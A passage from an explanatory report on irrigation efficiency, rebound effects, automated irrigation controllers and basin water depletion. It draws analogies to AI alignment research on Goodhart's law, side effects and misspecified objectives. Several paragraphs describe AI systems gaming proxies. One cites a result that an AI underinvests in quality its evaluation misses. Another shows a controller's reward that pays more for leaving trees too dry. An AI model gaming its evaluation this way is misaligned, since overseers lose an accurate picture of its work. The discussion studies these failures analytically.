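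Lankford recognizes the problem and builds other scenarios that aim to reduce depletion without reducing crop production. They combine higher efficiency with measures such as a shorter growing season, stored water or a smaller irrigated area. The claim that a farm can cut evapotranspiration by 5–10% in this way without lowering yields is disputed. Lankford's case for it relies on good timing and better farming generally.

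The model also reproduces the paradox when the original farmers keep withdrawing 4.20 million m³ after the improvement. They can then expand from 400 to 756 hectares, and total depletion rises by about 6%. In *The iGains4Gains model guides irrigation water conservation and allocation*, Lankford, Amdar and colleagues (2025) applied a later version to hypothetical futures for the Amman–Zarqa basin in Jordan. They looked for ways to reduce consumption, maintain crop production, lower carbon emissions and leave more water for nature. They found it difficult to achieve all four at once and expect trade-offs that may include a rebound in consumption.

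### Does efficiency have to produce "new" water?

An older dispute, from California, is partly about the purpose of efficiency. Frederiksen and Allen (2011) proposed a common way to evaluate uses that take water out of a stream. Gleick, Christian-Smith and Cooley (2011), in *Water-use Efficiency and Productivity*, treated their paper as typical of a "basin approach" that attributes little potential to efficiency because it assumes that somebody downstream reuses most losses. They objected that the approach underestimates how much water evaporates without benefit, ignores gains in output per unit of water, and leaves out benefits such as cleaner water and lower energy use.

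Only the first objection concerns whether water is saved, and it is a question of measurement. The basin approach allows for useless evaporation, which Perry and others classify separately as non-beneficial consumption. The two sides disagree about how much of this evaporation there is and what share better equipment can prevent.

The second objection is that irrigation should be judged by yield per unit of water rather than by water saved. In the newspaper essay *Transcending Old Thinking about California Agricultural Water Use*, Gleick points out that Californian field and seed crops yielded about 1.6 tons per acre-foot of water in 1989 and nearly 2.5 in 2009, with no increase in total withdrawal. That is a large benefit, but it reveals little about depletion, because crops may have consumed a larger share of the water withdrawn. Gleick adds that these gains would not have happened if California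 had followed the basin approach, but that approach allows growing more food as long as the extra food isn't counted as water made available to cities or rivers.

Frederiksen, Allen, Burt and Perry replied in 2012. The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Gleick grants that the basin approach helped clarify questions of scale, and recalls farmers with efficient systems who said they weren't saving any water but were harvesting much more. Perry, on the other side, co-wrote the 2021 paper that describes modern pivots as producing real water savings when the farm withdraws less.

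### No rebound, and no saving either

Spain modernised much of its irrigation between 2002 and 2015, partly to save water, and Spanish economists have made some of the best arguments against expecting a rebound everywhere. The maize-farm model by Berbel and colleagues implies that a Spanish district could modernise without any rebound in withdrawal if its boundaries are fixed and its crops are well watered.

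A district could also modernise without any real saving. If withdrawal falls by a third while consumption stays the same, the reduction must come mainly from return flow. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues cite the Riegos del Alto Aragón, a large irrigation scheme in north-eastern Spain, as an example of shrinking return flows that harm other users. Both sides could be right about the same district, because one is looking at the farmers' behaviour and the other at the river downstream.

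Berbel and colleagues concede that water consumption rises on farms that were short of water, and that farming more land or switching crops can cause a rebound. The main disagreement is over how common those conditions are. Farms short of water are probably not rare in dry basins, where governments most want to save water.

### How a field result becomes a false promise

Governments go on assuming that efficient irrigation saves water, even though the savings are so uncertain. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues call this belief a "zombie idea", one that persists however often researchers refute it. Their clearest evidence comes from the World Bank.

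In a 2017 report on water scarcity, the World Bank originally claimed that underground drip and micro-irrigation could greatly improve yields "while reducing total water consumption". It cited a single study, by Ayars, Fulton and Taylor (2015). Ayars complained to the bank that the study had found reductions in water *applied*, not water consumed. The bank then deleted the phrase about consumption, but did not add that higher yields usually involve higher consumption. The bank had also promised savings in a 2016 report, based on one study that measured applied water.

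In the invented field, confusing the two words would make a saving of 6.7 units look like 33.3. Planners can then enlarge the error by multiplying the saving measured in a field trial by the number of hectares they intend to modernise. That calculation is valid only if farmers behave as they did in the trial and nobody was using the water that drained away.

Few of the people involved have a reason to look for the mistake. Farmers receive a subsidy and earn more, manufacturers sell more equipment, and politicians avoid taking water away from anyone. Aid organisations need projects to fund, and pipes require more funding and cause less political trouble than quotas. The people who lose return flow may live far downstream, lack formal water rights or notice the loss only years later.

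Pérez-Blanco and colleagues did not test how much each of these incentives matters, but they give an example of selective quotation by Netafim, an Israeli maker of drip equipment. The company told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that an international farming initiative considered drip the most efficient irrigation technique. It left out the advice in the same passage to treat reported efficiency gains with care and to check how much water would remain for other users in the basin.

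## What do automated irrigation controllers optimise, and what have trials measured?

Most irrigation controllers are designed to keep the soil wet enough for the crop while applying as little water as possible. Trials usually measure much the same things, the water applied to a plot and the condition of the plants. These measures suit a farmer who pays for water and sells the crop, but the World Bank's mistaken claims also relied on measuring applied water.

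### From soil sensor to open valve

A controller treats the soil around the roots as a tank. Ding (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, describes DRLIC, a controller for almond orchards. The top 60 cm of the test soil held about 180 mm of water at *field capacity*, the level above which water starts to drain away. The *wilting point*, at which trees can no longer take up enough water, was about 60 mm. Ding sets a lower limit halfway between the two, at 120 mm, because almond trees keep their full yield above it.

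An evening's decision might then go as follows:

1. Probes at two depths measure how wet the soil is. Suppose they show 123 mm.
2. The controller uses temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind to estimate how much water will turn to vapour by the next evening, and allows for any rain in the forecast. Suppose the loss is 5 mm and no rain is due.
3. Without irrigation the soil would drop to 118 mm, so the trees need at least 2 mm.
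4. The controller opens the valve. DRLIC's sprinklers apply about 0.46 mm a minute, so 2 mm takes between four and five minutes.
5. The next evening it reads the probes again, so any error in the forecast shows up in the new starting level.

Controllers differ mainly in the third step. The simplest start watering when the soil reading falls below one threshold and stop at another. With a starting threshold of 120 mm, such a controller would do nothing at 123 mm, although the soil will be too dry by the next evening. Farmers can prevent this by raising the threshold, but they then water earlier than they need to on cool days. Rules can also combine several readings. *Development and field evaluation of a low-cost fuzzy logic irrigation controller* describes a vineyard system that watered for 32 to 36 minutes when the soil was dry and the day hot and bright, and not at all after rain.

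Another common method uses weather-station data to estimate how much water the crop lost the day before, then replaces that amount. It overwaters when a cool day follows a hot one, and Ding notes that operators usually add a safety margin.

*Model predictive control* instead simulates several irrigation schedules over the coming days, picks the one with the lowest total cost, carries out only its first step and repeats the calculation the next day. The results depend on how well the model describes the soil, and Ding argues that growers have not used the method because each orchard needs its own model.

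In *reinforcement learning*, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score, or *reward*. DRLIC makes only one decision a day, and Ding calculates that it would need 384 years to learn in a real orchard. Ding therefore trained it in a simulator built from two months of soil readings and ten years of weather records. So DRLIC needs a model of each orchard too, although mostly for training.

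Language models can advise farmers directly or propose an amount of water for other software to check. *AgroAskAI* (2025) presents an adviser for smallholders and compares its answers with those from ChatGPT and CROPWAT, a conventional irrigation calculator. On water conservation, the adviser gave practical steps in 13 runs, while ChatGPT gave none in 20. The comparison covers only the content of the answers, so it doesn't show whether farmers who followed them used less water.

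### One reward function, term by term

DRLIC, a learning controller, is designed to maximise a reward that its software calculates each evening. The software adds up a penalty for each irrigated area and makes the total negative, so the best possible reward is zero. Each penalty depends on how much water the soil holds at the end of the day and how much the controller applied, both in inches (1 inch is about 25 mm).

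| Soil water at the end of the day | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Above field capacity | 3 × excess + 8 × water applied |
| Between the lower limit and field capacity | 3 × water applied |
| Below the lower limit | 10 × shortfall + 1 × water applied |

Ding uses the excess and the shortfall as a proxy for tree health because the system does not measure growth or yield. A shortfall carries the largest weight because dry soil harms the trees most. When the soil is already too wet, the weight on water applied rises to 8. Between the two limits, only the water applied counts, so the controller does best by letting the soil dry almost to the lower limit and holding it there. Ding tried many combinations of weights and kept those that scored best in training.

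The formula's weight on water drops from 3 to 1 when soil moisture falls below the lower limit. If the controller applies 0.2 inches and the soil ends the day just above the limit, the penalty is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. If the soil instead ends the day 0.01 inches below the limit, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.2, or 0.3. On a single day, the controller therefore earns a higher reward for leaving the trees slightly too dry, which is the opposite of what Ding intended.

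A separate safety check makes up for this by switching to the weather-based method for the day whenever the soil model predicts that DRLIC's choice would leave soil moisture below the limit. In a simulated 246-day season, soil moisture fell below the limit on 21 days without the check and on none with it. Ding attributes those 21 days to weather unlike that in the training data, but the step in the reward may have contributed.

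The reward has no term for evapotranspiration, drainage or the source of the water, so it penalises a millimetre that would have evaporated as much as one that would have seeped to an aquifer. The lower limit is meant to keep the trees transpiring freely, so DRLIC can cut water use mainly by reducing drainage, runoff and soil evaporation.

### Six almond trees for 15 days

Ding compared DRLIC with a threshold controller and a weather-based controller on six young almond trees in raised beds, with each controller watering two trees. Over 15 days, DRLIC applied 9.52% less water than the weather-based controller and 3.79% less than the threshold controller. It kept soil moisture above the lower limit throughout, while the trees on the threshold controller were too dry for part of four days.

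A trial on six trees is too small to show that the software caused the 9.52% difference. Ding cites research in which evapotranspiration varied from 3 to 5 mm between trees in a single orchard, which is a much larger difference. On two windy days the safety check also overrode DRLIC, so the weather-based method controlled four of the six trees.

The real saving may also have been smaller than the cut in applied water. Under weather-based control, the soil was above field capacity, so much of the extra water probably drained away.

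Ding nevertheless extrapolates to all 1.53 million acres of California's almonds. In a simulated season, DRLIC used 10.21% less water than the weather-based method, and applying that percentage statewide gives a saving of 19.94 billion gallons (75 million m³) a year. The calculation assumes that every orchard uses the weather-based method and counts the whole reduction as saved water. Its starting figure for total water use also looks far too low. Spread over the orchards, it comes to about 120 mm a year, which trees losing 3 to 5 mm a day would use up in about a month.

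### A language model inside a numerical controller

By 2026, researchers were building language models into the control loop. In Mímir (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system designed for field crops, a language model reads the state of the soil, the crop's growth stage and the forecast, then proposes an amount of water. A simulator calculates the consequences, and the model can revise its proposal up to three times. Ordinary software then compares a set of amounts around the proposal, including no irrigation, and picks the one that breaks the fewest physical limits at the lowest cost. A final check stops the system from filling the soil beyond field capacity.

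The language model also keeps notes on mistakes that recur from season to season, but it cannot change the simulator, the limits or the way the system scores itself. Liu and colleagues define the score for a season as

cost = *w*<sub>W</sub>*W* + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *w*<sub>R</sub>*R* + *w*<sub>L</sub>*L*

where *W* is the irrigation applied, *S* is the accumulated shortage of water in the soil, *R* is runoff and *L* is the water that sinks below the roots. Each *w* is a fixed weight.

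This formula counts return flow as a penalty. A litre of irrigation that sinks below the roots raises the score twice, as irrigation and as drainage, whereas a litre that the crop transpires raises it only once. That makes sense where drainage carries fertiliser into a river or ends up in a salty aquifer, but where it refills a neighbour's well, the formula penalises a benefit to the basin.

Liu and colleagues replayed field records for potatoes in Michigan and maize in Texas and Colorado, reserving the last 40% of each record for testing. They calculated what each controller would have done and scored all the controllers with the same formula.

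| Controller | Cost | Irrigation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mímir | 100.9 | 2.58 |
| Threshold, refilling at half the usable water | 134.3 | 10.58 |
| Replacing evapotranspiration | 440.7 | 12.70 |
| What the farms actually applied | 790.5 | 5.32 |
| DRLIC | 924.5 | 0.35 |

The irrigation figures are far too small to be season totals, so they are more useful as ratios. Mímir applied about 51% less water than the farms had. DRLIC applied the least and scored worst because it left the crops short of water. Ding had designed DRLIC for almonds and trained it on a different reward, so its result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but it does show that a percentage of water saved can't be judged without knowing the state of the crop.

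The comparison favours Mímir because Mímir chooses each irrigation by its simulated cost, while the threshold and replacement rules are fixed and not designed to minimise any cost. The table also leaves out a purely numerical controller that searches with the same simulator, so it does not show how much the language model adds. Larger language models did not do consistently better. When Liu and colleagues removed the simulator's look-ahead, the cost rose nearly fivefold, from 149.5 to 730.5, and irrigation fell by 86%. Removing the notes or the revisions had a much smaller effect.

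Mímir was tested only on a computer, with no crop grown under its control, so the 51% is a prediction about applied water, and yield was not measured.

### Two seasons in Puglia

The strongest recent field trial used a far simpler controller. Researchers at the University of Bari compared sensor-controlled irrigation with growers' usual practice at two sites in Puglia, southern Italy, in 2023 and 2024. *Precision farming cuts water use while raising crop yields, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in the journal *Plants, People, Planet*.

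In the tomato field, sensors 30 cm deep took readings every ten minutes to track how hard roots must pull to draw water from the soil, expressed as a negative pressure. The valve opened when the reading fell below −30 kilopascals and closed when it returned to −10, a threshold rule that involves no learning. In the grower's plots, irrigation relied on experience and on how the plants looked.

| Tomatoes | Grower | Sensors | Difference |
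|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation, 2023 (mm) | 410 | 350 | −15% |
| Irrigation, 2024 (mm) | 470 | 400 | −15% |
| Total yield, average (tonnes per hectare) | 102.9 | 138.6 | +35% |
| Saleable yield, average (tonnes per hectare) | 72.7 | 111.2 | +53% |

Tedone (2025), in *Smart processing tomatoes cultivation*, reports a 12% saving from a 2023 trial in a commercial field in Puglia, probably the first season of the same experiment. Tedone also reports that the automatic valves saved labour.

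This is an excellent result for the grower, but it is unclear whether the crop consumed less water. A drone survey in August 2024 found that 52% of the sensor-controlled canopy was cooler than 29°C, compared with 21% of the grower-controlled canopy. Leaves cool themselves by transpiring, so the cooler plants were probably losing more water. The larger harvest also suggests more transpiration, although steadier watering may have raised yields in other ways.

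A rough calculation shows that the sensor plots could have consumed more water than the grower's plots despite receiving less. The grower's plots received an average of 440 mm of irrigation a year and the sensor plots 375 mm, or 15% less. If 70% of the grower's water turned to vapour, those plots consumed 308 mm. The sensor plots would have consumed more than that if over 82% of their water turned to vapour, and about 10% more if 90% did.

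The plots also had a fixed size, whereas a farmer can change the area planted. Irrigation allowances were tighter in 2024, when the sensor plots needed 400 mm and the grower's plots needed 470 mm. A farmer who kept the same allowance could have used the difference to plant about 17% more tomatoes, and the higher yield would have made planting more of them more attractive.

The effects were smaller in the table grapes. The sensor-controlled vines received 14.5% less water in 2023 and 8.2% less in 2024. Yields did not differ significantly in the first year and were higher in the second.

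Other recent reports put the saving higher. *Smart teknik kan rädda tomater från torka* (Sjöholm, 2026), a Swedish news report about a sensor attached to Italian tomato plants, quotes the researcher Michela Janni as saying her team has saved 30–50% of the water. *Multi-Scale Remote-Sensing Phenomics Integrated with Multi-Omics*, a scientific review, gives a saving of about 20% for maize, with no loss of yield, when infrared readings of the canopy are used to control the sprinklers. Such percentages depend heavily on how wasteful the irrigation used for comparison was, so they can't be used to rank the technologies. Very small trials add to the uncertainty. *Comparative Analysis of Soil Moisture- and Weather-Based Irrigation Scheduling for Drip-Irrigated Lettuce* compared one sensor-scheduled plot with one weather-scheduled plot on 135 square metres in all, which makes it hard to separate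 the effect of the controller from any difference between the plots.

### When a controller uses more water

A controller that works as designed can increase water use. The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluation of California Weather-Based “Smart” Irrigation Controller Programs* (Mayer, DeOreo and colleagues, 2009), which examined 2,294 properties, mostly family homes, where water agencies had promoted controllers that adjust watering to the weather. The study compared water bills from the year before and the year after installation and corrected for differences in weather. Outdoor use fell by 6.1% on average, or about 179 m³ per property.

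The average combines increases at some properties with decreases at others. Mayer and colleagues divided the water each garden received by the amount its plants needed in theory. This ratio fell at 56.7% of the properties and rose at 41.8%. The median garden had previously received 95% of its theoretical requirement where the ratio rose, and 137% where it fell.

The controllers aim for a ratio of 100%, so they should cut watering in gardens above that ratio and increase it in gardens below it. Mayer and colleagues say that a controller that hits the target can count as successful even if the property uses more water, though a city trying to save water in a drought would probably disagree.

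The controllers may not be the only reason watering rose in some gardens and fell in others. Households that water unusually little one year often water more the next, whatever equipment they have, and unusually heavy users often cut back. Some of the increases were also in gardens that already got more water than their plants needed, since the gardens where watering increased had previously received an average of 131% of their plants' needs. Poor installation or settings could explain those increases.

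Savings may also take time to appear. At 384 properties with three years of records after installation, nearly all with the same type of controller, water use was 6% higher in the first year, 7.8% lower in the second and 16.4% lower in the third. A public appeal to save water during the 2007 drought affected some of the northern properties in the study, and Mayer and colleagues could not separate its effect from the controllers' effect.

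They recommend giving controllers to people who overwater, rather than to everyone who uses a lot of water, because a large garden may need it. Stanford University's *Weather-Based Irrigation Controller Pilot Study Expands to Phase Two* describes a scheme for the campus homes that used the most water. The 19 participants cut their use by 30% compared with 2013, a reduction 50% larger than in homes outside the scheme. That implies the other homes cut their use by about 20%, so the controllers may account for only about 10 percentage points of the participants' reduction.

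The same thing could happen on farms where water is short. The almond soil in the earlier example holds 180 mm when full and has a lower limit of 120 mm. A grower with little water might let it dry to 90 mm before irrigating and accept a smaller crop. A controller with the standard setting would start irrigating at 120 mm, so the trees would transpire more and yield more, without anyone having decided that the extra nuts were worth the extra water.

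The controller's setting matters more here than the type of software. The 120 mm limit and the yield curve behind it are based on the assumption that the farmer wants the largest possible harvest. A farmer could choose a lower limit and use the same controller to ration water precisely. Automation may also make it practical to irrigate more often or on more land, if a lack of labour had prevented this.

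### What the trials counted

The trials measured different things over very different periods, but none of them followed the water beyond the plot or the property.

| Test | Water measure | Place | Period | Could the irrigated area grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRLIC (Ding) | Applied | Six trees | 15 days | No |
| Mímir (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated: applied, runoff and drainage | Records from research and farm fields | Several seasons, replayed | No |
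| Puglia (Nordqvist) | Applied | Plots at two sites | Two seasons | No |
| Garden controllers (Mayer and colleagues) | Outdoor use | 2,294 properties | One year before, one after | Treated as fixed |

None of these studies measured the effect of AI control on a basin or how a whole farm used the water that a controller freed. The Puglia trial and the garden study provide the best field evidence on automatic control, and neither depended on software that learns from experience. The closest thing to a basin-level test is the US government's model of a Nebraska watershed, but it simulated a fixed scheduling rule rather than AI control.

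Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, that rebound effects are one way AI could amplify environmental harm. Agriculture is one of their three case studies. They draw on a literature review and six interviews, two for each case, which they describe as illustrations and not as evidence of how common the harm is. For irrigation, the warning is a reasonable guess based on what farmers have done with pivots and drip lines. A controller could make the rebound larger by raising yields and saving labour, or smaller if its owner sets it to stay within a fixed amount of water.

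## Is this a wrong objective, a shared-resource problem or both?

An irrigation controller can keep the soil exactly as moist as the farmer asked while the basin loses water. Whether the objective was wrong depends on whether one means the controller's, the farmer's or the government's. The three main explanations of what went wrong suggest different remedies.

### Wrong proxy, shared water or missing limit

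Perhaps governments chose the wrong proxy. They wanted less depletion, but they paid for efficiency or for cuts in applied water. The wrong proxy would cause problems even if every farmer cared only about the river. The same cut in applied water can save the basin a lot of water or none. An official who ranks grant applicants by that cut may therefore fund a farm whose drainage a neighbour was already using and reject one that loses a lot of water to evaporation.

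A different explanation is that farmers share the water. Even a farmer who measures depletion perfectly gains by pumping, because they keep all of the extra harvest while everyone with a well in the basin shares the damage. Since the 1960s, economists have calculated how fast farmers should pump an aquifer to maximize their combined earnings. According to Utrecht University's *Optimal groundwater pumping strategies that include surface water*, keeping to such a plan requires all the farmers to cooperate fully or obey an authority.

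The fault may also lie with the government for failing to limit total water use, rather than with the farmer or the controller. The farmer wanted a bigger harvest and got one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. Contracts between people have the same gaps and depend on outside support, such as the law, to fill them. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a farmer's objective to include the needs of every user downstream. The law has to protect those users, but in the western United States it mostly let farmers consume more of the water they withdrew.

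### A model basin

A small model can separate these explanations. It represents a basin with 1,000 farms, all like the invented field. A farm whose crop transpires *x* units of water at efficiency *e* withdraws *w* = *x/e*. Depletion is 70% of withdrawal with the old equipment (60% efficient) and 95% with the new equipment (90% efficient). Each unit withdrawn costs the farmer $1, and the new equipment costs $34 a year. The crop earns 5*x* − *x*²/36 dollars, so each extra unit transpired adds less income than the one before.

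farm profit = 5*x* − *x*²/36 − *w* − equipment cost

Suppose that each unit of depletion does $1 of damage. Of that, 60 cents falls on the basin's farms, whose wells have to reach deeper, and 40 cents falls on a town and a wetland. If *D* is total depletion,

value to the basin = sum of all farm profits − *D*

A farmer bears only 0.06 cents of the damage from each unit the farm depletes, so farmers in the model ignore it. They add water until the last unit earns no more than it costs to withdraw, which happens when 5 − *x*/18 = 1/*e*. The crop gets 60 units with the old equipment and 70 with the new.

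| Per farm | Equipment chosen | Withdrawal | Depletion | Value to the basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate farms, before | Old | 100 | 70 | $30.0 |
| Separate farms, after | New | 77.8 | 73.9 | $28.2 |
| Perfect depletion meters, no price | New | 77.8 | 73.9 | $28.2 |
| One owner, who counts withdrawal | New | 64.4 | 61.2 | $36.9 |
| One owner, who counts depletion | Old | 79.0 | 55.3 | $40.3 |
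| Cap on withdrawal | New | 65.0 | 61.8 | $36.7 |
| Cap on depletion | Old | 65.0 | 45.5 | $42.3 |
| Cap on depletion, efficiency subsidy kept | New | 47.9 | 45.5 | $36.5 |

Buying the new equipment raises a farm's profit from $100 to about $102, so every farmer buys it. Withdrawal falls by 22%, depletion rises by 6%, and the basin loses nearly $2 per farm. Each of the other rows changes part of this arrangement. The dollar figures are invented, so they show how the explanations interact but not how large each effect is in a real basin.

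### A perfect meter without a price

Giving every farmer a perfect depletion meter changes nothing in the model, because the reading has no effect on profit.

One of the trials in Bangladesh came close to testing this. Chakravorty and colleagues gave 2,000 rice farmers a plastic pipe with holes in it that stands in the field and helps them irrigate only when the crop needs water. In agronomists' trials, the pipe cuts water use by about 30%. In this trial, fields with the pipe held 19% less water and were about 9% more profitable, but only where farmers paid for each hour of pumping or for the fuel.

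The researchers assigned the pipes at random but not the prices, so other differences between the villages may also have affected the results. Paying for pumping also differs from paying for damage to a neighbour's well. The trial supports the narrower point that farmers have little use for better information about water when using more of it costs them nothing extra.

### A single owner

If one company owned all 1,000 farms, it would bear the 60 cents of damage that separate farmers ignore, but it could still measure the wrong thing. If it treated all withdrawn water as lost, it would buy the new equipment because that seems to lose less water. It would be about $1 per farm better off each year if it counted depletion and kept the old equipment.

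The misinformed owner raises the basin's value by $8.7 per farm compared with separate farms using the new equipment, and counting depletion correctly adds another $3.4. So both the sharing and the wrong proxy do harm in this basin. The sharing does more, though other numbers could reverse that order. Even the well-informed owner depletes more than is best for the basin, because the town and the wetland bear the remaining 40 cents.

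Real aquifers seem to fall between the cases of separate farms and a single owner. Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner (2026), in *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?*, estimate that farmers over California's Central Valley aquifers pump as if 41% of their future pumping costs depended on what other people pump. They also find that, across most of the world's aquifers, an extra unit of water is usually worth more than it costs to pump today. Farmers who ignored the future completely would keep pumping until the two were equal. The 41% doesn't directly measure sharing, though, because a single owner who cared too little about the future could pump the same amount.

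### A cap with the old proxy in place

With the old equipment, the best depletion for the model basin is 45.5 units per farm. If the government caps depletion at that level but keeps subsidising efficient equipment, farmers still buy it. Depletion stays at 45.5, but the basin's value falls from $42.3 to $36.5 because the extra harvest is worth less than the $34 spent on the equipment. Under this cap, the wrong proxy wastes money but no water, and a controller that minimises applied water can't increase total depletion.

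Now suppose officials cap withdrawal, the old proxy. They see that farms depleting 45.5 units withdraw 65, so they set the cap at 65. Farmers then buy the new equipment. Their meters still read 65, but depletion rises to 61.8, 36% above the intended level.

Depletion is both a wrong-objective problem and a shared-resource problem. Sharing the water gives farmers a reason to take too much, and no limit stops them. Basing the subsidy on a better proxy would not have removed that reason, but whether a limit works depends on the choice of proxy.

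A price could replace the cap. If farmers paid $1 for each unit they depleted, they would keep the old equipment and stop at 45.5 units. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems that learn while interacting with one another. In its model, payments can restore the best outcome for the whole group even though the party that pays doesn't control the others.

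### How well does Goodhart's law fit?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

| Type | How the proxy fails | Closest case in irrigation |
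|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | Funding the projects with the largest predicted savings |
| Extremal | The usual link to the goal breaks at extreme values | Cutting irrigation much further than anyone has tested |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the link | Replacing the equipment, which changes the share of withdrawal that becomes depletion |
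| Adversarial | Other people respond and break the link | Farmers irrigating land that planners assumed would stay dry |

The causal type fits best. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills but forgets that many windmills together slow the wind. In the model basin, farms with the old equipment deplete 7 units of water for every 10 they withdraw, so withdrawal is a good guide to depletion as long as nobody changes the equipment. The programme then cuts withdrawal by changing the equipment, which raises depletion to 9.5 units for every 10 withdrawn.

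The extremal type fits poorly. On the drip-irrigated maize in Nebraska, applied water became a better guide to consumption as irrigation fell further.

The adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Like the breeders, farmers who irrigate more land change something the authorities had assumed was fixed. But the breeders were trying to raise the number of dead cobras they could be rewarded for, while farmers expand for the harvest, which would pay them even if nobody measured water savings.

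El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing a measure further is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. More efficient irrigation equipment can produce either result, since it may leave water depletion unchanged or raise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, whereas in irrigation it depends on where the water was going before the upgrade and how the farmer responds.

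*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that optimising a proxy doesn't always do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes "benign" cases, in which extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. On a field where all the unused water evaporates, withdrawal equals depletion, so a water meter is enough to measure depletion.

Goodhart's law explains why the subsidies paid for the wrong thing, but not why a farmer with a perfect depletion meter keeps pumping.

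### Side effects and omitted variables

AI researchers have a separate term, "negative side effects", for harm to things that an objective leaves out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for moving a box, which will probably knock over a vase in its way because its objective doesn't mention the vase. They add that the real aim is to avoid harming others, since nobody minds a side effect that everyone likes. The almond controller DRLIC fits the description in one respect, because its reward doesn't account for where the drainage goes.

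The comparison has limits. A robot can usually go round a vase, but a crop can't grow without turning water into vapour, so some depletion is unavoidable. It is also hard to say what counts as having no effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that stopping may not be neutral, for example when a robot is carrying something heavy. In irrigation, a farmer who switches to drip reduces the water reaching a neighbour's well, but so does one who stops irrigating. And if the baseline is the landscape before farming, the high water table that flood irrigation created under Idaho's Snake River plain was itself a side effect.

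*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a situation closer to that of people downstream. It studies simulated settings in which an assistant that helps one user reduces what bystanders can do. An irrigator who loses return flow is harmed in much the same way, because they have fewer choices even though nobody has damaged their farm.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Under further conditions, the person eventually becomes worse off than at the start, whichever things the objective includes. In one example, a recommendation system optimises two of the four things its designers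 value, and total value rises at first but later falls below its starting level.

They also prove that if the system must leave the omitted things unchanged, and the objective values the rest correctly, every gain in the objective is a real gain. A cap on depletion works similarly because, with *D* fixed in the model basin, any increase in total farm profit raises the basin's value by the same amount.

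Their model has one person and one AI system, and the person who sets the objective suffers from what it leaves out. When a farmer's objective leaves out the river, the loss falls mostly on other people. Even a controller perfectly aligned with the farmer's wishes might ignore the river, because the farmer may not care about it. The omitted variable also doesn't have to fall to its minimum. Farmers in the model basin stop at 70 units of crop water because using more would not pay.

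In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions an AI system puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation misses. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers do the same. Wang and Huang's result would apply to a controller tuned to score well on applied water and yield. It is less relevant to the farmer, who has no duty to protect the basin.

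Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable system tends to produce a catastrophe in a complex environment if its fixed goal depends only on outcomes and captures too little of what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids this and still gives useful results. Flood irrigation limited farmers in a comparable way, because a farm with a right to 100 units of water could deplete only 70 of them. The scale is very different, though, because the paper is about systems far more capable than people, while the new equipment in the model basin raises depletion by 6%.

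All of this work on omitted variables concerns one party's objective. The closest AI research on shared resources looks at agents that serve different people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists overuse of common resources among the possible failures of such agents, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests language-model agents on a shared energy reserve.

### Is depletion always harmful?

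In the model basin, each unit of depletion does $1 of damage, but using up water can still be worth that cost. If the new equipment cost $20 a year instead of $34, the basin would gain about $12 per farm from adopting it, even without a cap and with the same rise in depletion. A programme that raises depletion fails to save water but may still leave people better off overall.

Greaney and colleagues estimated how far pumping from the world's aquifers departs from the best rate. They combined satellite measurements of stored groundwater from 2003 to 2016 with data on crops, energy prices and geology. For each aquifer, they inferred from the pumping how much weight users give to future profits. They compared this weight with two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and economic growth and the other on long-term interest rates. Users draw down 61% of aquifers too fast by the first benchmark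 and 79% by the second.

The damage is smaller than those shares might suggest. The table compares four ways of using the aquifers with the best possible path.

| Way of using the aquifers | Loss, as a share of their value |
|---|---|
| As now | 2.6–2.9% |
| Pump only what flows in, so that levels never change | 2.9% |
| Pump the same volume every year | 3.4–5.4% |
| Ignore all future costs | 9.2–12.9% |

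One reason the present loss is modest is that overpumping lowers the water table, which makes pumping more expensive and partly limits further overpumping. Another is that losses far in the future are small in today's money once discounted. The total loss is still between $2.6 trillion and $8.4 trillion.

Holding water levels constant forever does no better on average than continuing current practice, because the median aquifer is already roughly stable and most aquifers hold less water than they should. Freezing them at today's level would stop them from refilling. The best plan for most is to pump less for some years, let the level rise, and then pump only what flows in. In the Central Valley, this would mean cutting pumping by nearly half at first, and the aquifers would be full by about 2040. Even constant levels would be an improvement in the Central Valley, the Indus Basin and northern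 China, where aquifers are still losing water.

These estimates leave out some of the damage that matters most here. Greaney and colleagues count the higher cost of pumping from a lower water table, but not the effect on rivers and wetlands. Including that effect would probably strengthen the case for pumping less. They also treat each aquifer as a single tank, so their estimates miss wells that run dry beside heavily pumped fields.

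Their results also cast doubt on "stop depletion" as a goal for a water programme, because the median aquifer is not being depleted but, by their estimate, still holds too little water.

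## Which limits and measurements have reduced water depletion?

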